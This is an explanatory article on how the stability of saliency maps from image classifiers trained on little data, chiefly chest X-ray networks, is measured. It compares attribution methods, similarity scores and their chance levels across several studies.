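# Stability of saliency maps from image classifiers trained on little data: how it is measured and what it can guarantee

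## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean to call one stable?

A saliency map is an array of scores, the same size as an image, that records how much each pixel or region counted towards an image classifier's output. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the image. An attribution method computes the map from a trained classifier and an image. Researchers use saliency maps to check what a classifier relies on. They often do this in medical imaging, because a network can reach high accuracy there by picking up on something other than the disease. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017 and are still used. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, all from that period.

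Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise pneumonia from a few hundred labelled chest X-rays. For one patient's X-ray, the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and the heat map lies over the lower right lung, about where a radiologist would look. An engineer then retrains the network on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new network also gives a probability of 0.9 for the same X-ray, but its heat map lies along the edge of the heart.

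That case is invented. In real ones, the predictions can change along with the map. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, both accuracy and the overlap between saliency peaks and expert-marked regions of chest X-rays varied over five runs that differed only in their initial weights. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained the chest X-ray classifier CheXNet with 50 seeds and found that the predicted probabilities for a single radiograph varied substantially. Anyone who sees a map change should therefore first check whether the prediction changed too.

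### How the common methods compute a map

Write $f_c(x)$ for the score that a network $f$ gives to class $c$ on an image $x$ with pixels $x_1, \dots, x_d$.

The oldest of these methods for deep image networks is the **input gradient**. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ is a natural measure of how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights:

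$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For a colour image, the map's value at each pixel is the largest value over the colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. The map measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which can differ a lot from how much the pixel contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on $x$.

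Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the real image:

$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, however the network uses it. This is a problem for X-rays, where air-filled lung is dark.

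Raw gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, so that its value at any one image means little. **SmoothGrad** averages the map $M$ over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

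"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and that averaging maps over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little further difference. The researchers judged both settings by eye because they had no ground truth to score a map against.

**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, works inside the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

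$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map has only as much detail as the grid, which is 14 × 14 in the widely used VGG network. Software then stretches the map to the size of the image, so it looks like smooth blobs. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, note that the blobs are more pleasant to look at than scattered gradient maps, but are blurrier when the grid has fewer cells. Blurred maps also have less fine detail that could differ between two trainings, so some of any stability they show may come from low resolution.

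LIME and SHAP never look inside the network. For **LIME**, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out random sets of patches, record the network's output each time, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f_c(z) - g(z') \big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is a list with a one for each patch kept and a zero for each patch greyed, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered images close to the original. The model $g$ can use at most $K$ patches, and its weights are the map.

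**SHAP** asks how much the output changes when a patch joins the ones already visible, and averages that change over every order in which the patches could appear. With $N$ patches, and $v(T)$ for the network's expected output when only the set $T$ is known, patch $i$ scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|! \, (N - |T| - 1)!}{N!} \, \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big]$$

This is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that no other additive scoring meets three conditions they consider desirable, one of which is that the scores add up to the model's output. Each additional patch doubles the number of sets in the sum. With 50 patches there are more than $10^{15}$ sets, so for image networks software estimates the value, often from a random sample of the sets.

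### What can vary

A saliency map $S(f, x)$ is a function of a model $f$ and an image $x$. The model is itself the outcome of a process, which Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand make explicit in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* by treating the trained network as a random variable. The model depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the order of the training batches, and the training data $D$, none of which a radiologist can see in the heat map.

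Changing the training is what happened in the invented hospital. Let $s$ stand for the initial weights and batch order together. For a fixed image and architecture, the variance of one pixel's score over repeated trainings splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(S_i \mid D)\big]}_{\text{seed variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[S_i \mid D]\big)}_{\text{sampling variance}}$$

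Seed variance is the variance that remains when the training images stay the same, while sampling variance comes from which patients happened to be in the training set. An engineer who retrains on the same few hundred X-rays can estimate only seed variance, and a low estimate doesn't show how much the results would change with a different few hundred. What a different seed changes depends on the training setup. CheXNet starts from a network already trained on other images, so the seed that Zech and colleagues varied changed the batch order but not the initial weights.

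The image can also vary while the network stays fixed. We then compare $S(f, x)$ with $S(f, x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a little noise or a slight shift that doesn't change the predicted class.

The attribution method can also add randomness. Woerl and colleagues define a saliency method as a deterministic mapping, which fits the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. But LIME, SmoothGrad and sampled versions of SHAP draw random numbers on each run. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on one model and one input and found that the top features could differ between runs. Using more draws reduces this variation but takes more computing time, and it does not remove the variation due to training. A retraining study that uses LIME has to separate the two sources of variation, either by fixing the random draws or by first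 measuring how much the maps differ between runs on the same model and input.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability is how little a map changes when something that should not matter changes, so its meaning depends on which change is meant. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compares the maps of two separately trained copies of one architecture, InceptionV3, and calls their agreement repeatability. It uses reproducibility for agreement between InceptionV3 and a different architecture, DenseNet121. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), stability means consistency under small perturbations. The hospital's map clearly fails on repeatability, but it might still change very little when noise is added to the X-ray.

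Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* lists it as a separate requirement from stability, and an example from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows why. The example applies Guided Backprop, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, to a child's X-ray from a bone-age challenge. The maps for a trained network and a network with completely random weights are virtually indistinguishable. This makes the map extremely stable, but it also means the map cannot show anything the network learned.

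Faithfulness is hard to judge because careful methods can disagree even about a function that everyone understands. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value credits half to each input, since the output rises only once both have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something.

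Plausibility is how well a map matches what a human expert would mark, such as a radiologist's outline of pneumonia. A map can be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. No zoologist would mark snow, but the map was useful because it exposed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing of interest. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a reoffending score and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

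### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

What the hospital should make of its two heat maps depends on why it wanted one.

If the aim is to learn how the deployed network classified this patient's image, $f$ is fixed. Retraining produces another network, $f'$, and $S(f', x)$ describes $f'$. If one network relies on the lung and the other on the edge of the heart, faithful maps of the two should differ, and a method that gave the same map for both would fail to show this. Such differences are quite possible when data are scarce, because many different models can fit a few hundred images equally well.

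The opposite argument rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much of the research on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains two agreeing models differently is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend the assumption, and it looks too strong for retrained networks. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions only when two networks give equal outputs on *all* possible inputs. The hospital's two networks agree on one patient, and perhaps on a test set. Their gradients depend on how each function behaves around the image, where nobody has checked that they agree. So we can't tell from the shift in the heat map alone whether the networks use different information or the attribution method has magnified an unimportant difference.

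The other aim is to learn what in the data predicts the label, with the classifier serving only as an instrument. Woerl and colleagues, for example, describe training a classifier on tissue slides to find visual signs of how a patient will respond to therapy. They call the initial weights and the architecture extrinsic factors because these affect the map but have nothing to do with the disease. For this aim, seed variance is noise, and they propose to average it out over tens of separately trained networks. For input gradients, the average map (taken before the absolute value) equals the gradient of the networks' average score. It therefore describes the ensemble and may not describe any single network in it. They also hold the dataset fixed, so averaging does not remove sampling variance.

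Even a noise-free saliency map would describe the classifier rather than the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy compares a model's predictions with outcomes, while faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so even perfect accuracy and faithfulness would not show that the two work the same way. They accept such a map as a source of hypotheses, provided outside evidence supports those hypotheses. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, which may need only a few brain regions, such as those in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best accuracy. Low scores elsewhere mean that the classifier did not need those regions, but they may still be diseased.

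Some recent work nevertheless treats low variance as a kind of assurance. *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from few labelled scans, states a bound on explanation variance, which in the notation used here reads

$$\mathrm{Var}[S_i(f, x)] \leq C \, \frac{VC(\mathcal{F})}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled samples, $VC(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the class of models is, and $C$ is a constant. More labels mean steadier maps, and the paper calls this "a quantitative basis for interpretability guarantees". Yet an attribution method that returned the same blank map for every network and every patient would have a variance of zero at any $n$. Low explanation variance cannot guarantee faithfulness by itself, then, and what has to be settled is whether it can guarantee anything else that a developer or a clinician needs, and under which changes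 to the training or the image.

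## How is the difference between saliency maps measured, and does the choice of measure matter?

To call explanation variance low, a researcher needs a score for how much two maps differ. Many such scores exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of maps, as a small example shows.

Suppose we add up the scores within five regions of the X-ray for each of the invented hospital's two heat maps. Region 1 is the lower right lung, region 2 is the edge of the heart, and the other three lie elsewhere. The totals are $A = (10, 8, 3, 2, 1)$ for the first network and $B = (8, 10, 1, 2, 3)$ for the retrained one. Both maps put most of the weight on regions 1 and 2, but the highest total is in the lung for the first network and at the edge of the heart for the retrained one.

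### Scores for two maps

**Pearson correlation** measures whether the pixels that score above average in one map also do so in the other. For maps with $d$ pixels and means $\bar A$ and $\bar B$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (A_i - \bar A)(B_i - \bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i (B_i - \bar B)^2}}$$

Both example maps have a mean of 4.8. The products of the deviations from the mean add up to 54.8, and the squared deviations add up to 62.8 in each map, so the Pearson correlation is $r = 54.8 / 62.8 = 0.87$. Adding a constant to a map, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged, so $r$ can't show that the retrained network responds twice as strongly everywhere. A few very bright pixels can also dominate $r$.

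Another measure is cosine similarity, $\sum_i A_i B_i / (\lVert A \rVert \lVert B \rVert)$. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's mean. Without that subtraction, the two maps in the example have a cosine similarity of $170/178 = 0.96$.

**Spearman correlation** replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson correlation. If there are no ties and $\delta_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks,

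$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

The ranks are $(1,2,3,4,5)$ for $A$ and $(2,1,5,4,3)$ for $B$. The squared differences add up to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. Regions 3 and 5 contribute 8 of that 10, although neither scores above 3 in either map. A saliency map often has thousands of pixels close to zero, and Spearman correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the bright ones.

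**Top-k overlap** keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of each map, $T_k(A)$ and $T_k(B)$, and compares the two sets:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{|T_k(A) \cup T_k(B)|}$$

This ratio is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union or **IoU**. In the example it is 0 for $k = 1$, 1 for $k = 2$ and 0.5 for $k = 3$. Some papers instead report the share of the top $k$ pixels that the two maps have in common, which is 0.67 for $k = 3$. If that share is $o$, the Jaccard index is $o/(2-o)$, so the two measures rank pairs of maps in the same order, but their values are not directly comparable. Neither depends on the order of pixels inside the top set or on anything outside it.

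Another way to get a mask is to keep every pixel above a threshold $\tau$, usually after rescaling the map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. With $\tau = 0.2$, the example's masks are regions 1, 2 and 3 for $A$ and regions 1, 2 and 5 for $B$, which gives an IoU of 0.5. The IoU is 1 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0 at $\tau = 0.9$. The two masks can also differ in size. If one lies inside the other and is half as large, the IoU is 0.5 even though the bright area has not moved. Because the rescaling depends on the highest score, one outlier can shrink a mask. If the score of region 1 in map $A$ rises from 10 to 30, region 3 drops out of the mask at $\tau = 0.2$, although its own score has not changed.

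**Structural similarity (SSIM)** was designed to compare photographs. Software slides a small window over both maps, computes

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 \bar A \bar B + k_1}{\bar A^2 + \bar B^2 + k_1} \cdot \frac{2 \, \mathrm{Cov}(A, B) + k_2}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + k_2}$$

in each window, and averages the results. The means, variances and covariance are those within the window, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If we treat the five regions as one window and leave out the constants, the example scores 0.87, the same as Pearson correlation, because the two maps have equal means and variances. When those differ, SSIM drops. A map compared with a copy of itself at double strength has a Pearson correlation of 1 but an SSIM of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

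None of these scores depends much on how far a bright spot moves. A small spot loses all its overlap whether it moves by its own width or to the other lung. Measuring how far the map's centre of mass has moved accounts for distance, but it can miss other changes. A map with one spot in each lung can have the same centre as a map with a single spot on the heart.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat negative scores, which mark pixels that counted against the class. This choice can reverse a finding, as in a case cited by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, where Integrated Gradients maps seemed hardly to respond to randomised weights until researchers kept the signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* computed Spearman correlation both with and without absolute values, and cautioned that rescaling every map to the same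 range may hide peculiarities of some methods.

### Scores for many maps

Training the classifier $m$ times gives $m$ maps of the same image, $S^{(1)}, \dots, S^{(m)}$. One option is to average any of the scores above over all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of maps. The other options start from the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each pixel's saliency across the trainings.

The **per-pixel variance** $\sigma_i^2$ is itself an image, which shows where the maps disagree. Adding it up over all pixels gives the **trace of the covariance matrix**:

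$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^2$$

The trace of $\Sigma$ is the average squared distance between a map and the mean map. In the example the mean map is $(9, 9, 2, 2, 2)$, the variances are $(1, 1, 1, 0, 1)$ and the trace is 4. The trace leaves out the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, which show which pixels rise and fall together. Fine speckle that differs from training to training can therefore have the same trace as a large patch that appears in only some trainings, though only the patch would change which part of the image a radiologist thinks the network used. Estimating the off-diagonal entries is infeasible for a full-size map, because an image 224 pixels square has about 2.5 billion of them. The trace also depends on the units of the scores. Halving every score divides the trace by four, so an attribution method that returns small numbers looks more stable than one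 that returns large numbers.

Woerl and colleagues remove the units by dividing the size of the mean map by the size of the variation, which gives a **signal-to-noise ratio**:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

In the example, the ratio is $\sqrt{174}/\sqrt{4} \approx 6.6$, using the population standard deviation (dividing by $m$ instead of $m - 1$). Woerl and colleagues note that the ratio does not show the structure of the noise, so they checked it against SSIM on four images. The ranking of attribution methods was similar, except that LIME did somewhat worse.

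*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, a study of text classifiers by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, gives two constructed cases that show more exactly what is lost. The first can be applied to the X-ray. If the scores in regions 2 and 5 are swapped between the two maps, the maps become $(10, 10, 3, 2, 3)$ and $(8, 8, 1, 2, 1)$. Every region has the same mean and spread as before, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 6.6. But the lung and the heart now tie for first place in both maps, and Pearson correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.98. In the second case, adding a constant to one map and subtracting it from the other lowers the signal-to-noise ratio but leaves the correlation unchanged.

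Researchers also define "signal-to-noise ratio" differently. Bogaert and colleagues divide the variance of the mean map across features by the average of the per-feature variances, which gives $11.76 / 0.8 = 14.7$ for the original example. Adding 5 to every score in both maps leaves this ratio at 14.7 but raises the one Woerl and colleagues use from 6.6 to 11.6.

To compare many settings, Bogaert and colleagues recommend the average correlation between each map and the mean map. The mean should exclude the map it is compared with, because including it inflates the correlation. In the example, $A$ correlates at 0.97 with the average of $A$ and $B$, but at 0.87 with $B$ alone. Even unrelated maps of equal variance correlate at about $1/\sqrt{m}$ with their own average, or 0.32 for ten trainings. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this by computing the mean from 90 per cent of the maps, correlating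 it with the remaining 10 per cent, and repeating until every map has been left out. Before averaging the correlations, they convert each one to $z = \mathrm{arctanh}(r)$, which is closer to normally distributed. If the $z$ values have average $\bar z$ and standard deviation $s$, the confidence interval runs from $\tanh(\bar z - 2s/\sqrt{m})$ to $\tanh(\bar z + 2s/\sqrt{m})$.

The same saliency maps give a higher correlation when each is compared with the mean map than when they are compared in pairs, because averaging reduces noise in the mean map. If each map is a common pattern plus independent noise, and pairs of maps correlate at $r$, then a single map correlates with the common pattern at $\sqrt{r}$. The mean of many maps approximates that pattern, so a pairwise correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 with the mean map.

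The **intraclass correlation** comes from studies of whether raters agree. Each training counts as a rater, and each pixel as something to rate. There are several versions, of which the simplest is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{MS_b + (m-1) \, MS_w}$$

where $MS_b = \frac{m}{d-1}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$ measures how much the mean scores differ between pixels, and $MS_w = \frac{1}{d(m-1)} \sum_i \sum_k (S_i^{(k)} - \mu_i)^2$ measures how much one pixel's scores differ between trainings. The example gives $MS_b = 29.4$, $MS_w = 1.6$ and an ICC of 0.90. Unlike Pearson correlation, the ICC falls when one map is brighter than the other throughout. It also depends on contrast: the same amount of variation between trainings gives a lower ICC when the pixels in the mean map have similar scores.

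Several other measures are built on such distances, so they miss whatever those distances miss. They include MeGe and ReCo, which are used for networks trained on different subsets of the data, and Lipschitz estimates, which are used for altered images.

### What unrelated maps score

A score of 0.7 means little until we know what two unrelated maps would get. For IoU there is a simple formula. Suppose each mask covers a fraction $a$ of the image, and the masks are independent. A pixel then falls in both masks with probability $a^2$ and in at least one with probability $2a - a^2$, so

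$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{a^2}{2a - a^2} = \frac{a}{2 - a}$$

Two unrelated masks have an expected Jaccard index of 0.05 if each keeps the top 10 per cent of pixels, 0.11 if each keeps the top 20 per cent, and 0.67 if each covers 80 per cent of the image. In general, the expected index for masks that cover fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the image is $p_1 p_2 / (p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2)$. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, where they test whether two species share islands more often than expected by chance. They recommend subtracting the expected value from the observed index, so that zero means no association. Their proof assumes that the islands are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not, so the formula is only a first approximation for real maps.

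Cosine similarity has a high floor whenever all the scores are positive. If two maps have the same mean $c$, and around it unrelated patterns with standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2} = \frac{1}{1 + (s/c)^2}$$

When the scores vary by 20 per cent around their mean, this comes to 0.96.

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, ran into this problem with a real network. qZACH-ViT is a small image classifier trained on 50 images per class from each of seven medical datasets. It divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and produces its own saliency map as it classifies, by giving each patch a positive share of the evidence. Angelakis replaced all the trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after on 28 images, for the built-in map and five other attribution methods. One of the five, RISE, hides random parts of the image and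 records how the output changes. Two others, the rollout methods, trace how attention passes information through the network's layers.

| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap (chance: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
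| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The built-in map hardly changed after randomisation when measured by cosine similarity, but its top 10% most important patches overlapped with the original ones no more than a random choice would. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives 0.963 for two maps with no common pattern if their values have a spread of about 20 per cent around the mean. The two measures also rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the method most clearly sensitive to the weights, and its cosine similarity is the lowest, but its top-10% overlap is the second highest.

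Subtracting the mean, as Pearson correlation does, brings the average score of unrelated maps down to about zero, but if the maps are smooth, individual pairs can still score far from that average. With $n$ independent values in each map, the correlation between unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. A heat map 224 pixels square has 50,176 pixels, so the standard deviation would be about 0.004 if every pixel were independent. But if software stretched the map from a 14 × 14 grid, there are at most 196 independent values, and the standard deviation is at least 0.07. If the map amounts to ten or so smooth blobs, it is about 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 is unremarkable. The same problem is well known in brain research. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* argues that a chance level for the similarity of two brain maps has to come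 from random maps that are as smooth as the real ones. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that explanations of images may look steadier than explanations of texts because adjacent pixels are more correlated than consecutive words.

Maps can also resemble each other because important things tend to be in the same part of the picture. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) measured this with maps that people made by marking the informative parts of photographs. After blurring, two people's maps of the same photograph had an average rank correlation of 0.58, while maps of two different photographs, picked at random, still correlated at 0.18. The second figure is probably higher for chest X-rays, since patients stand in the same position and their lungs fill the same part of the frame. It can be measured for any set of saliency maps by comparing maps of different patients.

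SSIM has no single chance level. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise gets the lowest expected SSIM if we fix the average brightness of each patch and rule out negative covariance. A low SSIM between maps from two trainings may therefore mean that the networks rely on different things or merely that the attribution method is noisy. Blank regions raise the score, because where both maps are blank the formula reduces to $k_1/k_1 \times k_2/k_2 = 1$. If 80 per cent of the windows are blank in both maps, those windows alone contribute 0.8 to the average. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* uses 0.5 as its low baseline for repeatability, on the grounds that this is the midpoint between no similarity and identity. However, unrelated maps need not score at the midpoint, and SSIM can fall below zero.

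The signal-to-noise ratio has a floor too, because the average of a finite number of noisy maps is never exactly zero. For $m$ maps of pure noise with a mean of zero, the ratio is about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 1 for two maps and 0.19 for thirty. Taking absolute values first, as the original input-gradient map does, raises this floor to about 1.3 regardless of the number of networks, because the absolute value of standard normal noise has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60.

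### Do the scores rank networks alike?

Different measures sometimes agree on which networks' saliency maps change most. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, studied quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on small devices. They compared the maps of five networks, trained on pairs of everyday classes such as pizza and steak, before and after reducing the weights to 8 bits. Pearson correlation, SSIM and the IoU of the top 20 per cent of pixels ranked the five networks in the same order, both for Grad-CAM and for LIME.

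The levels of agreement were very different, though. For Grad-CAM on the network MobileNetV2, Pearson correlation was 0.81 and IoU was 0.57. For LIME on EfficientNet-B0, IoU was 0.143 at 8 bits and 0.128 at 4 bits, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. Rabbi and colleagues describe this network's LIME correlation of 0.228 as a correspondence of "under 23%" with the original, but a correlation is not a percentage of agreement. The share of variance that the two maps have in common is the square of the correlation, which is 5 per cent here.

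*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained each of its architectures from ten random seeds. LIME maps from different seeds correlated at about 0.85, but their top pixels overlapped less than those of Grad-CAM maps. LIME would therefore look more stable in a paper that reported only the correlation than in one that reported only the overlap.

The rankings themselves differ in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026). Elangovan and Ting trained three networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, to sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. All three started from weights learned on everyday photographs. Only the final layer was trained for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), and all the layers were trained from epoch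 11 to epoch 20. Elangovan and Ting compared each network's maps at epoch 8 with its maps at epoch 19 in the same training run. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so that changes in the maps could not be due to corrected mistakes.

They computed the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. LayerCAM instead weights every cell by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ computes the feature-map weights from higher-order derivatives. Their main score was the IoU of the areas where the rescaled maps exceeded 0.2. They also reported Pearson correlation, the movement of the centre of mass, and the change in concentration, which is the map's entropy at epoch 8 minus its entropy at epoch 19, so a negative value means that the map spread out.

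| Method | Network | IoU | Pearson | Change in concentration (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | −0.024 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | −0.050 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | −0.136 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | −0.049 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | +0.275 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | −0.516 |

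Elangovan and Ting's central result is that, as measured by IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. They hypothesize that InceptionV3's parallel pathways may cause this reversal.

Under both attribution methods, Pearson correlation ranks the three networks in exactly the opposite order to IoU. ResNet50V2, which the paper describes as universally unstable, has the highest correlation each time. So the choice of score changes the ranking at least as much as the choice of attribution method does.

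Mask size may be part of the reason. A threshold of 0.2 is low, so the masks may be large, and Elangovan and Ting report neither their size nor the IoU expected by chance. Independent masks that each covered 87 per cent of the image would have an IoU of 0.777, the same as InceptionV3's under LayerCAM. Masks can also grow or shrink between the two epochs. ResNet50V2's entropy under Grad-CAM++ rose by 0.516 bits, which corresponds to spreading over about 1.4 times the area. If its mask grew by the same factor, the IoU could not exceed 0.70 even if the bright area stayed in the same place. Under both methods, the smaller a network's average change in concentration, the higher its IoU. With only three networks, that could be a coincidence, but an effect of mask size would also explain why the scores of Rabbi and colleagues agreed with one another, since a top-20% mask has the same size before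 and after.

The reversal also depends on how one averages over classes. Elangovan and Ting weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, so tuberculosis, with 4 per cent of the test images, carries 53 per cent of the weight. The model with the highest IoU differs between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ only for pneumonia. Under both methods, InceptionV3 leads for tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet201 leads for normal and COVID-19 images. InceptionV3's overall lead under LayerCAM is 0.078 with the class weighting but only 0.019 in the appendix's significance tests. The per-class figures also give a lead of about 0.019 when every image counts equally. The method can still change individual scores substantially. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's IoU drops from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++.

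### Does stability belong to the network or to the method?

Elangovan and Ting base the position in their title on this experiment. They argue that a claim of stability for a network's explanations is incomplete without the attribution method, just as a claim of statistical significance is incomplete without the test. They object to measuring stability with one method and then describing it as a general property of the network, but they don't require different methods to agree.

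Elangovan and Ting answer three objections. The first is that one well-chosen method is enough. They reply that there is no agreed way to match methods to networks, and that Grad-CAM is common in medical imaging by convention. The second is that changing explanations don't matter while the predictions stay accurate. They reply that regulators and clinicians ask for trustworthy explanations as well as accuracy, and that their maps changed even on images the networks classified correctly throughout. The third is that the methods measure different things, so disagreement is to be expected and can be informative. They partly accept this, but think it strengthens their case, because one method's results then cannot be taken to hold for explanations in general.

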